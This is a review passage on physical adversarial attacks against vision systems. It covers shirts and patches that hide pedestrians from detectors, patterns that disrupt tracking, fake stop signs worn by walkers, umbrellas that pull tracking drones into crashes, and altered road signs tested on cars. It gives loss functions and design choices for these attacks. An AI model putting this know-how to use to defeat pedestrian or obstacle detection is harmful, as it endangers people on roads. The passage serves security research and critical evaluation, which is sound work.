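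For the main physical test, Xu and colleagues used a phone to film 24 videos, totaling 928 frames, indoors and on a street. Two or three people walked side by side or at different distances, one of them wearing the adversarial shirt. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes, which rules out frames in which the detector was working badly overall.

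| Pattern on the shirt | YOLO v2, digital | YOLO v2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth model | 48% | 37% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 47% |

The cloth model added 20 percentage points to the filmed success rate on YOLO v2. Weakening the total-variation term, which keeps the pattern smooth, raised the digital success rate to 82% but lowered the filmed rate to 51%, presumably because the camera did not record the sharper detail.

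The shirt worked well only up to about 4 m away and 20° from straight ahead. At 30°, part of the print had turned out of view and success dropped sharply. Beyond 7 m, the camera no longer recorded the pattern clearly. In further tests at one to two metres, the shirt hid a person running on the spot in 63% of frames but a seated person in only 32%, because sitting covered part of the print. At a busy crossroads, the figure was 54%. A car at 30 km/h covers 4 m in about half a second, so an attack that works only at this range is more relevant to a slow delivery robot than to traffic.

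The detection threshold also favoured the attack. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.7, so a person with a score of 0.6 counted as hidden. Both detectors still found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes at this threshold, so it was not unreasonable, but a vehicle designed to avoid missing anyone could use a lower one. Patterns made for one detector rarely worked on the other, succeeding in 10% or 13% of digital frames, depending on which detector they were made for. Optimising on both detectors together raised the digital rates to 53% on YOLO v2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN.

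In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) also wanted a shirt that would not look suspicious. They optimized the patch to resemble a chosen picture, such as a dog, and used a simpler formula to simulate random creases by displacing points. The patch lowered the average precision of YOLOv3-tiny to 6.5%, compared with 2.5% when it did not have to resemble a picture. In the physical test, one participant wore a print about 21 cm square roughly 3 m from the camera, walked back and forth and from side to side, and sometimes covered the pattern with a hand as a control.

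The paper's headline figure for this test is a "true positive rate" of 92%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of frames with a missed person in which the patch was visible. A useless patch left uncovered in 90% of the video would also give a rate of about 90% if the detector missed people at random. A pedestrian's safety depends instead on the share of frames with a visible patch in which the detector missed the person. The paper's abstract gives 65% as the physical success rate.

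### Patterns that cover the whole body

An adversarial print on the chest doesn't work when the camera is behind the wearer. From 2022, researchers addressed this with AdvTexture, a pattern that repeats across a whole length of fabric so that some part of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which tests defences with such clothes, describes how they are made. The optimisation renders a 3D figure from many sides, places it in front of different backgrounds and bends the cloth with thin-plate splines. A tailor then sews the printed fabric into clothes.

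Researchers then tried to make such clothes look ordinary. AdvCaT, from 2023, builds a camouflage pattern out of patches of colour around movable control points. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) assembles the camouflage from small tiles instead. It optimises the shape of the colour regions in each tile and which tile goes in each position on a shirt and trousers. Because each tile contributes part of the effect, the pattern should depend less on the camera seeing the whole garment.

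Wang and colleagues render the wearer with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a body as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. The program calculates how changing each blob's colour would affect the detector's score, and recolours only the blobs that make up the clothes. The researchers took 912 background photographs from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars, and produced versions in rain, sun, dusk and darkness. In the composite images, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time, averaged over several detectors. The patch of Thys and colleagues, tested in the same way, succeeded 12.6% of the time, a fair indication of how much less effective a small pattern on the front becomes when the wearer turns.

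However, the training and test images used the same 3D human model, so the digital test varied the viewpoint and weather but not the wearer. The researchers also made real clothes and reported that they worked at various distances and angles, but the 86.2% figure was not measured on those clothes.

Clothing may hide its wearer from a detector in most video frames and still expose them every few steps. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) therefore optimises the pattern over entire video sequences, using a physical simulation of the cloth, and reports lower worst-case exposure than earlier attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) extends the approach to detectors that also use a thermal camera, and films volunteers in groups of two to four.

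### A patch filmed from an approaching car

Cao and colleagues object to how most of this research measures success. Average precision counts a box as an error if it overlaps too little with the person's true outline box. A patch that makes the detector draw one box around the head and another around the legs can therefore lower average precision almost to zero, even though the detector has clearly found somebody. Common definitions of attack success rate have the same problem. Cao and colleagues expect a car to brake for such boxes, which is plausible but untested. A partial box could still cause errors in software that estimates distance from a person's apparent height, because a person whose box is half as tall as it should be seems twice as far away.

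The practical attack success rate, an alternative to average precision, counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all, and an image as a success if it contains at least one hidden person. This is a strict test for each person but a lenient one for each image, since one miss among many people is enough, and even random patches scored between 16% and 23%. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Cao and colleagues optimised patches on YOLOv4 and tested them on seven other detectors with the Inria photographs. Their own attack, P3A, lowered average precision to 22.4%, while an earlier attack, T-SEA, lowered it to 24.6%, but T-SEA had the higher practical attack success rate, at 23.3% against 17.4%.

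For the strongest candidate boxes, P3A minimises the product of box confidence, the probability of "person", and IoU with the largest person in the picture. The largest person is usually the nearest, and so the one the car would hit first. Half of the time, P3A also pads the training image with empty space, which makes people small relative to the whole picture, as they are in images from a car. On seven collections of driving photographs, the resulting patches hid at least one person in 45% to 66% of images, depending on the surrogate model, compared with 36% to 57% for T-SEA.

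In the physical test, one pedestrian stood still in the road, facing the camera, with the pattern printed on an A4 sheet at chest height. A phone inside a car filmed at 30 frames per second as the car drove the last 20 m to the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. When the pedestrian held blank paper, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. With the P3A patch, the longest unbroken period in which YOLOv4-tiny missed the person was 69 frames, or 2.30 seconds. With three older patches, including the one by Thys and colleagues, it was between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

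This measure is much more relevant to road safety than average precision because it distinguishes one long gap from scattered misses. At 7 km/h, the car covers about 4.5 m during the 2.30-second gap, which the paper places in the last 4 m before contact. The whole approach takes about ten seconds, or about 300 frames. If the longest gap was 69 frames, the detector must have found the person at least occasionally before then, although the paper also describes it as failing completely when the patch was present.

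At 7 km/h, a car can stop within a metre once the brakes are on, so even one earlier detection might have prevented a collision if the software had acted on it. At 30 km/h, the car covers the last 4.5 m in about half a second and should have started braking long before. The test shows that a sheet of office paper can hide a person from a small public detector at close range for more than a moment. The test used only the phone's video, not the car's own cameras or brakes. The published results give one duration per patch and no measure of variation between runs.

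### Attacking three stages at once

A detector calculates scores, fits boxes and then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) argues that an attack on one stage leaves the others free to compensate, and its method, TriPatch, targets all three:

L_conf = mean of c_n

L_box = mean of IoU(B_n, B*) × c_n

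L_NMS = mean over pairs of log(1 + exp(IoU(B_i, B_j) − τ)) × c_i × c_j

Here c is the confidence of a box B labelled "person", B* is a ground-truth box, and τ is the overlap above which two boxes count as duplicates. Minimising the sum lowers the confidence scores, moves boxes away from the person and pushes high-confidence boxes apart. Another term limits the patch's brightness and contrast so that it prints well.

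The method is weaker than the older objective in one respect, because it lowers the mean confidence instead of the maximum. Suppose ten boxes cover a pedestrian and the threshold is 0.5. If nine score 0.3 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.36 and the detector reports the person. If all ten score 0.45, the mean is higher but the person is hidden.

It is also unclear how the third term helps to hide anyone. Non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it cannot hide a person by itself, and boxes that lie further apart are more likely to survive. The term may still help because it includes the confidences and so lowers them. In the paper, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5, as measured by average precision. But average precision also falls when surplus boxes are scattered around a person whom the detector has found. Counting the people with no box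 at all would show whether the term helps to hide them.

In the physical test, volunteers wore a patch 24 cm square in offices, corridors and places with complex backgrounds. For the measured part, the camera was 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m away and the wearer faced it directly or at 30° to either side. There were 180 runs. The paper describes the success rates as high and plots them in a graph, but its account of the test does not state which detector was used, how many volunteers took part or whether the camera moved. It also does not explain whether a run counted as a success if the detector missed the person in one frame or only if it missed them in every frame.

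### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The filmed tests differ in almost everything that affects the outcome.

| Study | Detector | People and site | Distance and movement | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLO v2 | People holding a board | Not reported | Nothing | "Quite well" |
| Xu and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Two or three people, one in the shirt; indoors and street | People walking, phone camera; best within 4 m | Frames with wearer missed and companion found | 57% |
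| Guesmi and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny | One person; site not reported | About 3 m, person moving | Missed frames in which the patch was visible | 92% |
| Cao and colleagues | YOLOv4-tiny | One person standing in a road | 20 to 0 m, camera in a car at 7 km/h | Longest time without any detection | 2.30 s |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Not reported | Volunteers; offices, corridors | 0.5–1.5 m | Runs, 20 per combination | Graph only |

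The same attack on the same detector can produce very different figures. With the patch of Thys and colleagues, the average precision of YOLO v2 was 2.1% according to Guesmi and colleagues, 5.7% in the TriPatch paper and 76.3% according to Cao and colleagues. The first two results are for the Inria photographs, in which people are large. The third is an average over eight other collections, seven of them recorded for driving research, and most people in these images are small. There the patch did little better than a random pattern, which gave 81.7%. The size of the patch relative to the person also matters. When Guesmi and colleagues halved the scale of their own patch, the average precision of YOLOv3-tiny rose from 6.5% to 59.0%.

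The repeat tests in these papers were run by rivals who used the older attack as a baseline for their own new one, so independent replication would help. Xu and colleagues ran the published code of Thys and colleagues on their own training videos, resized the pattern and put it on a shirt, although it had not been designed for clothing. Their 18% result is therefore weak evidence of how well the original board works. The A4 print that Cao and colleagues filmed is closer to the original use, and it hid the person for only 0.40 seconds at a stretch.

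For two older attacks, the tables in the TriPatch paper and in the paper by Guesmi and colleagues agree to the second decimal place on every detector that both include. Separate experiments are very unlikely to match this closely, so at least some of the numbers were presumably copied from an earlier publication, and the agreement is probably not replication.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because the camera, people and scoring stay the same. In one such comparison, modelling cloth raised the shirt's success rate from 37% to 57% of filmed frames. That increase is better evidence of what makes a shirt work than the 57% is of the chance that a particular robot would miss the wearer.

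## What crowds change

Most filmed tests of adversarial clothing show one wearer in plain view of the camera. On a busy pavement, other people walk in front of the wearer, the wearer turns and stops, and anyone more than a few metres away is small in the image. These conditions make a printed pattern less effective. However, a crowd also makes detection harder even without an attack, and it lets someone carry a pattern close to a machine without standing out.

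### People in front of the pattern

A person 50 cm wide standing 8 m from a camera blocks a strip 62 cm wide at 10 m, enough to cover a 30 cm shirt print and most of its wearer. Partial cover can also weaken the attack. For example, the shirt made by Xu and colleagues worked much less often when the wearer was seated.

But whatever covers the pattern usually covers part of the person too, which can itself cause a miss. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) separated the effect of covering a person from the effect of the adversarial pattern. They tested eleven models, including vision-language models that respond to a written request with a bounding box. They first pasted a plain grey square over the middle of each person, then replaced it with an adversarial patch, and counted only the images in which the model had still located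 the person behind the grey square.

In 999 street images recorded by Waymo's cars, the model MiniCPM-V 4.6 located the person in about 510 images without a square over the person's middle and 366 with it, a drop of more than a quarter. InternVL3-2B showed no drop, locating the person in about 276 images without the square and 305 with it. Researchers who test an adversarial pattern in a crowd without this kind of control could blame the pattern for misses that a shopping bag would also have caused.

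Every image in this benchmark contains one person, and the researchers added all the patches digitally. They chose single-person images because the vision-language models generally output only one box, so a request for "the person" would be ambiguous in a group. When the patch defeated the detector GDINO-Base on the street images, the model usually put a box on the patch (18.0% of the images counted) or somewhere else (20.9%), and rarely output nothing (1.4%). With other people in view, a misplaced box might land on one of them, which this benchmark can't test, and the software that receives the box would have no obvious sign of an error.

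### Overlapping boxes and swapped identities

Non-maximum suppression can delete a correct box when two people stand close together. If each person's box is 40 by 120 pixels and the second lies 12 pixels to the right of the first, the boxes share 3,360 of the 6,240 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.54. With a suppression limit of 0.5, the detector keeps the higher-scoring box and discards the other as a duplicate.

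An adversarial pattern can hide its wearer more easily when a companion stands close by, because many detectors discard the lower-scoring of two heavily overlapping boxes. To hide a lone wearer from a detector with a threshold of 0.25, the pattern has to push all of the wearer's scores below 0.25. Beside a companion who scores 0.80, it only has to lower the wearer's score from 0.86 to 0.75. This gives the attacker only a limited advantage, since the companion's box covers most of the same area and can still trigger a stop. Once the two people move apart, their boxes overlap less and the wearer's box returns. Detectors that directly output one box per object avoid the problem.

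Tracking software stores earlier positions only for people it has already detected. If a wearer it hasn't yet detected steps out from behind somebody else, it has no earlier position to fill a gap. It also has to match each box to a person. Many trackers use a Kalman filter to predict each person's next box from their previous movement, then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair predicted and detected boxes so that their total overlap is as large as possible.

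Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, designed a patch to disrupt this pairing. Apart from the usual smoothness term, their objective is to minimise

β [ mean(w_i / W + h_i / H) + 1 − mean IoU(P_i, T_i) ] + δ mean(s_i)

where T_i is the true box around a person, P_i is a false box that the patch produces, and s_i is the person's detection score. The width w_i and height h_i of the person's box are divided by those of the whole frame, and β and δ are weights. The IoU term makes the false box resemble the true one, while the last term weakens the true one.

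Suppose a pedestrian slows down and their real box overlaps the predicted box with an IoU of 0.54. A false box of 36 by 110 pixels that lies within the predicted box has an IoU of 0.83 with it. If this pedestrian is the only person in view, the tracker assigns their identity to the false box and treats the real pedestrian as a new arrival. A planner that estimates speed from earlier positions may then have to restart its estimate.

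Long and colleagues tested the patch digitally against the trackers ByteTrack and FairMOT on four public video collections. They also filmed two pedestrians, one carrying the printed patch. To capture the effect on bystanders, they divided the average fall in two standard tracking scores by the share of boxes under attack. This measure is higher when one carrier disrupts the tracking of many people, but it also depends on the size of the group. If both scores fall by five percentage points, the result is 0.1 when one of two people carries the patch and 0.5 when one of ten does.

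### Two pedestrians who imitate a stop sign

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses a group in its attack instead of treating it as an obstacle. In this appearing attack, a false stop sign is meant to make a car halt. The researchers optimised a pattern so that YOLOv5 would detect it as a stop sign, with an extra term to keep it close to a photograph of a red camellia. On unseen images, YOLOv5 detected a stop sign at the position of the altered flower in 32.6% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower.

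The researchers then tested the pattern in the driving simulator CARLA. SimLingo, a model that interprets camera images in words and turns the result into driving commands, drove the car. The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction and had either one pedestrian wear the whole pattern or two pedestrians wear half each. The left pedestrian stood slightly behind the right one so that the halves lined up in the car's camera. In the walking version, the pedestrians followed the pavement at about the car's speed and stopped before the road. The table shows in how many of ten runs the car came to a full stop while SimLingo reported a stop sign.

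| Print | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Left half of the plain flower | not tested | 0 | 3 |
| Left half of the adversarial flower | not tested | 0 | 3 |
| Right half of the plain flower | not tested | 0 | 2 |
| Right half of the adversarial flower | not tested | 0 | 2 |

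Two preliminary tests show why the pattern's size mattered. The car stopped when the researchers put the pattern on a stop-sign pole, and also when they enlarged a single pedestrian until the print was as big as a real sign. A normal-sized shirt has too little area, but two shirts together have more.

Movement made the clearest difference. Across all seven designs, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with two standing ones. The researchers suggest that walking kept the print in view for longer, so the car slowed repeatedly on its approach and was already slow when it reached the junction. However, with the full adversarial pattern, SimLingo reported a stop sign less often when the pair walked (22.3 times per run) than when they stood still (25.8). It also reported pedestrians less often when they walked (1.6 times per run, compared with 8.3). The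 timing of the false stop-sign reports, or the drop in pedestrian reports, may therefore have mattered more than the number of false signs.

The evidence for the adversarial pattern itself is much weaker. The car stopped in five of ten runs with the pattern and three of ten with the plain flower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.65). Even compared with plain shirts, with one stop in ten runs, p is 0.14. For the half pictures, the optimised and plain versions had identical results. SimLingo also reported six stop signs per run at this junction with no pedestrians present, so a stop-sign report during a halt does not prove that the shirts caused it. It seems safer to conclude that two people wearing shirts with large red flowers can sometimes make this model stop when they walk beside a slow car.

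Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose SimLingo because it was the only one of 27 available driving models that stopped properly at stop signs, and they tested it at one junction in clear midday weather. The print was a texture on a digital figure, so no printer, creased cloth or real lens affected it, and the program could use the car's exact speed to set the walkers' pace. Real accomplices would have to judge that speed by eye and could keep up only with very slow traffic. The two halves of the print would also line up from just one viewpoint, and anyone who walked between the pair and the car would hide part of the image.

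A single person may still be able to affect a car, despite the ten failures with one pedestrian. The researchers cite an earlier CARLA attack in which a patterned pedestrian caused a car to speed up and hit them. That pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which made the pattern appear much larger.

### Drones that follow a person

A drone that follows a person stays close and keeps its camera on them, so a pattern can remain in view for minutes. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting the pattern on a second drone, which can place it anywhere in the first drone's view. They tested the idea on a public model and dataset.

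In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) used one drone to attack another in a laboratory. The target was a palm-sized drone whose network, PULP-Frontnet, estimates a person's position from a small greyscale image. In this white-box attack, the attacking drone carried two printed patches and turned to show whichever one should push the target towards a chosen path.

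| In the flight space | Mean distance of the target drone from the attacker's chosen path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The last figure, from the flight with a person present, is the best but is misleading, because in the second half of that flight the person drew the target drone away from the attacker and happened to walk in a way that kept it near the chosen path. The first two figures differ by only 10 cm, while the distance within each flight had a standard deviation of about 24 cm. The researchers attribute the large errors to air resistance on the patch, which prevented the attacker from flying fast. The experiment shows that a flying print can draw a small drone away from a person, and that one real person can draw it back.

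*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it tested commercial drones, which track one chosen person. The software stores a picture of the person at the start, searches each new frame for the best match and draws a box around it. The flight controller then moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens a printed umbrella towards the drone. The tracker locks on to a small part of the print and the box shrinks, so the controller moves the drone forwards, as it would if the person had moved away.

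The pinhole camera model gives the result. If the box shrinks to a fraction *s* of its former width and stays on the same part of the umbrella, the drone restores its size at a distance of

Z_new = s × Z

so a box of half the width brings a drone from 12 m to 6 m. A collision needs a much smaller fraction. The researchers therefore optimised some patterns so that the tracker picks an ever smaller part as the drone approaches.

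When designed with full knowledge of the tracking model, these progressive patterns brought the drone to within 0.5 m in every trial, while the simpler ones never did. For safety, though, the experimenters carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for bringing it within 9 m, the range of a net gun. But the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m, so in some trials the drone was already within that range at the start.

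The flights with commercial drones are the strongest evidence in this section because they show a printed object changing the movement of finished products. Each drone flew autonomously ten times, and the researchers did not know what models the drones ran. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never hit anyone. Two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, follow from about 2 m away. The Neo crashed in six flights and the X1 in eight. Only one printed umbrella worked, a non-progressive design that resembles a standing person. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten tests.

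Their relevance to crowds is less certain. The training and test videos mostly show one person. In the only case with a passer-by, the researchers added the umbrella pattern to a video digitally, and the tracker's box stayed on the umbrella. They explain that the tracker searches only an area around its last box, and that a smaller box means a smaller search area. The attack shrinks the box, so it should also make a bystander less likely to enter the search area. This reasoning applies to trackers that follow one chosen target, but not to a car that has to detect everyone.

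An umbrella is also easy to bring into a public place. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal in an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9% found the adversarial design suspicious.

### Predicting where pedestrians will walk

Robots and cars in crowds also have to predict people's paths. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested whether small errors in past positions could make these predictions unreasonable. Their attack shifts the recorded positions of one person by R, with no single shift larger than 20 cm, and looks for

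‖Ŷ_t^j − Ŷ_t^1‖ < 0.2 m

for any other person *j* at any future time *t*. Here Ŷ is a predicted position and person 1 is the one whose past the attack has altered. The model then predicts that two people will walk into each other, which real pedestrians rarely do.

Six models predicted such a collision in 7% to 16% of cases before the attack and in 59% to 90% after it, although the average shift was only 3 to 11 cm. Random noise with an average shift of 20 cm raised the rate for one model, D-Pool, from 7% to only 18%, so the direction of the shifts matters much more than their size. Shifts made for one learned model often worked on others, but they had almost no effect on an older model with an explicit rule that people avoid each other. The older model predicted collisions in at most 1.3% of cases, but it is less accurate in general.

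With shifts of up to 3 cm, retraining on attacked examples also reduced D-Pool's collision rate from 37% to 15%, while the average error of its ordinary predictions rose from 57 to 60 cm.

These experiments used the recorded movements of real groups, but no camera, printed pattern or robot. A patch could in principle cause the same error by shifting the box that a detector draws around a person. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 5 cm at a distance of 10 m is five pixels. But the attacker would have to control the shift over eight or nine successive observations and know where everyone else was. Saadatnejad and colleagues did not test whether a machine given the false prediction would brake, swerve or carry on.

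### How many people the tests included

The table counts the people in these experiments and in the most relevant clothing tests.

| Study | People | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two or three, one in the shirt | Filmed indoors and on a street |
| *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* | Groups of two to four | Filmed |
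| Cao and colleagues | One | Filmed from a moving car |
| Long and colleagues | Two, one with the patch | Filmed; other tests digital |
| Liang and colleagues | Exactly one | Digital |
| Hanfeld and colleagues | One or none | Laboratory flights |
| Xie and colleagues | One followed person; one passer-by in a single edited video | Flights of commercial drones |
| *Dynamic Deception* | One or two | Simulation |
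| Saadatnejad and colleagues | Recorded groups | Position data only |

None of the filmed tests in the table reports results for a dense crowd with people constantly passing in front of the pattern. Xu and colleagues came closest when they filmed their shirt at a busy crossroads. Few tests in any setting measure how an error affects a vehicle's behaviour. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identified 21 highly relevant papers from 9,748 search results, after filtering partly by place of publication.

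The success rates of adversarial clothing cannot predict how often a machine would miss a wearer on a crowded street. Occlusion could lower the miss rate by covering the print, or raise it by leaving less of the person to detect. Even a machine that reliably missed the wearer might still brake for the people on either side. The danger is greater when the wearer is the first to step into its path.

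No study in the table used delivery or service robots, so the results for cars and drones may not apply to these robots. A pavement robot travels at about walking speed, so a person could easily keep a pattern in front of its camera.

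## Traffic signs and what production cars do with a misread frame

Before a car brakes or accelerates, its tracking software combines detections from many camera frames, and a planner then determines whether and when the car has to act. An attack can therefore fool the detector most of the time without changing the car's behaviour. Traffic signs offer the best evidence on this, because several research teams have tested altered signs on unmodified production cars.

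Few studies examine how an attack affects the vehicle's behaviour. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as vehicle behaviour that departs from its functional or safety requirements. They left several papers out of their taxonomy because these reported network errors but not what the vehicle did next.

### How tracking bridges a gap

As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the usual tracker starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it once the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. They use H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system.

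With such a rule, the effect of an attack does not grow in step with its success rate. If something happens with probability p in every frame, independently of the other frames, the average wait until it happens k times in a row is

N = (p^−k − 1) / (1 − p)

frames. Suppose that the camera delivers 20 frames per second and a pattern hides a sign in a random half of them. The tracker needs 30 frames on average, or 1.5 seconds, to pick up the sign. It then keeps the sign for 126 frames, or 6.3 seconds, before six misses in a row remove it. The attack has a success rate of 50%, yet the tracker holds the sign about 80% of the time. If the pattern hides the sign in 90% of frames, the average wait for four detections in a row is more than nine minutes, so the tracker will almost never pick up the sign during an ordinary approach.

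Where the misses occur also matters, because an attack can make a car run a stop sign only if it keeps the sign out of the tracker until the car is too close to stop at the line. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With hard braking of 6 m/s², that is about 10 m from 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph.

### A whole driving system in simulation

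Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs meet this condition. They printed full-size signs, put them at the roadside and filmed with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view. They divided this range into nine bands and ran at least 400 frames from each through the detectors. They then used a driving simulator in which they randomly deleted the sign from the list of detections, at the miss rate they had measured for each band. The rest of the system was a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers for speed and steering. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

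They tested five pairings of attack and detector: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, on YOLO v2; the hiding signs of Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN; and the method from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and Lu, 2022) on YOLO v3 and v5. Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, but the signs never caused the car to cross the line.

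In the attack by Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 m. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so the tracker would have registered the sign before the car had to brake.

The highest figure, 71.2% for RP2, is also a poor measure of the pattern's effect. YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, but every miss at that distance counts as a success for the attack. By the same scoring, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the pattern accounts for about five percentage points of the 71.2%. Between 10 and 15 m, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one (76% against 71%).

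Wang, Luo and colleagues then revised the attacks in two ways. They call the result SysAdv. Earlier attacks gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight during optimisation, but a driving car records far more frames in which the sign is small. By the pinhole formula, a sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D pixels wide, with f the focal length. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v while the camera records η frames per second, then by the time the sign has grown to s pixels the camera has recorded

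F(s) = (η/v) × (D₀ − fL/s)

frames. The derivative, ηfL/(vs²), gives the number of frames per pixel of growth, so a sign half as wide turns up four times as often. SysAdv samples sizes in this proportion. It also limits the optimisation to distances at which a miss can change the outcome, from the minimum braking distance out to the furthest point where the detector finds an unaltered sign. A pattern that does not have to work at very close range can work better further out.

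The table compares the share of frames missed within that critical range. It also gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the line with the revised pattern. The car never crossed the line with the original patterns. A dash marks speeds the researchers left out because the car did not always stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Missed, original | Missed, revised | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
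|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| Jia and Lu on YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| Jia and Lu on YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average violation rate over these six settings is 72%. It was 20% with only the new size distribution and 28% with only the restricted range. The 10% in the last row required an additional smoothness term, because without it YOLO v5 detected the sign in about 96% of frames between 10 and 15 m and the tracker continued to track it.

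The car's braking matters as much as its tracker. At 35 mph with hard braking, the original pattern of Jia and Lu caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. With deceleration limited to a gentle 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in up to half the runs. At that deceleration the car needs 36 m to stop, but YOLO v5 missed the altered sign in every frame beyond 35 m. A real car could presumably brake harder after detecting the sign late. The revised pattern succeeded in about 98% of runs across all these settings.

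All of these attacks are white-box. The simulation deletes detections independently from frame to frame, but real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames share the same light, angle and distance. A long run of misses makes a tracker drop an object, so the zeros for the original attacks may slightly understate the risk.

Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues on the same system, with a pedestrian in place of the stop sign. They digitally inserted the pattern into filmed video and counted the runs in which the car hit the pedestrian. The averages below cover YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and each figure comes from 30 runs.

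| Speed | Original shirt pattern | Revised shirt pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

Unlike the original stop-sign attacks, the original shirt caused failures of the whole system, and speed made a large difference. Between 5 and 10 m, the detectors found the wearer in at least 93% of frames with either pattern, so the collisions happened because detection came too late. It is harder to tell how much the shirt contributed, because the collision table has no runs with a pedestrian in plain clothes, and a detector that cannot find an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m may well miss distant people too. A strong effect from a printed shirt at 20 m or more is also doubtful, since Xu and colleagues had found that their filmed shirt worked well only within about 4 m.

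*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a central reason to test attacks on hardware, where the vehicle reacts to what its cameras record. It also describes a contrasting case in which printed patches on the road made automated lane centring steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring corrects the steering continuously, so a run of misread frames affects the car immediately. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates several safety mechanisms in a widely used driver-assistance system to assess how far they limit such attacks.

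### Demonstrations on single cars

Researchers began testing altered scenes on production cars several years before SysAdv. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes both an image that turned on a Tesla's automatic wipers and a flaw in the car's lane recognition. According to The Register (2019), stickers on the road could make a Model S swerve into the oncoming lane. The team found the flaws in 2017 and 2018 and reported them to Tesla, which had apparently fixed them by publication.

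The team had full administrator access to the Autopilot computer, according to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. In a reply printed by Electrek, Tesla dismissed the wiper test because the team had displayed the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The paper used a black-box method to make speed-limit signs with changes meant to be hard for people to notice, and reports that these signs consistently fooled a car's system under real driving conditions.

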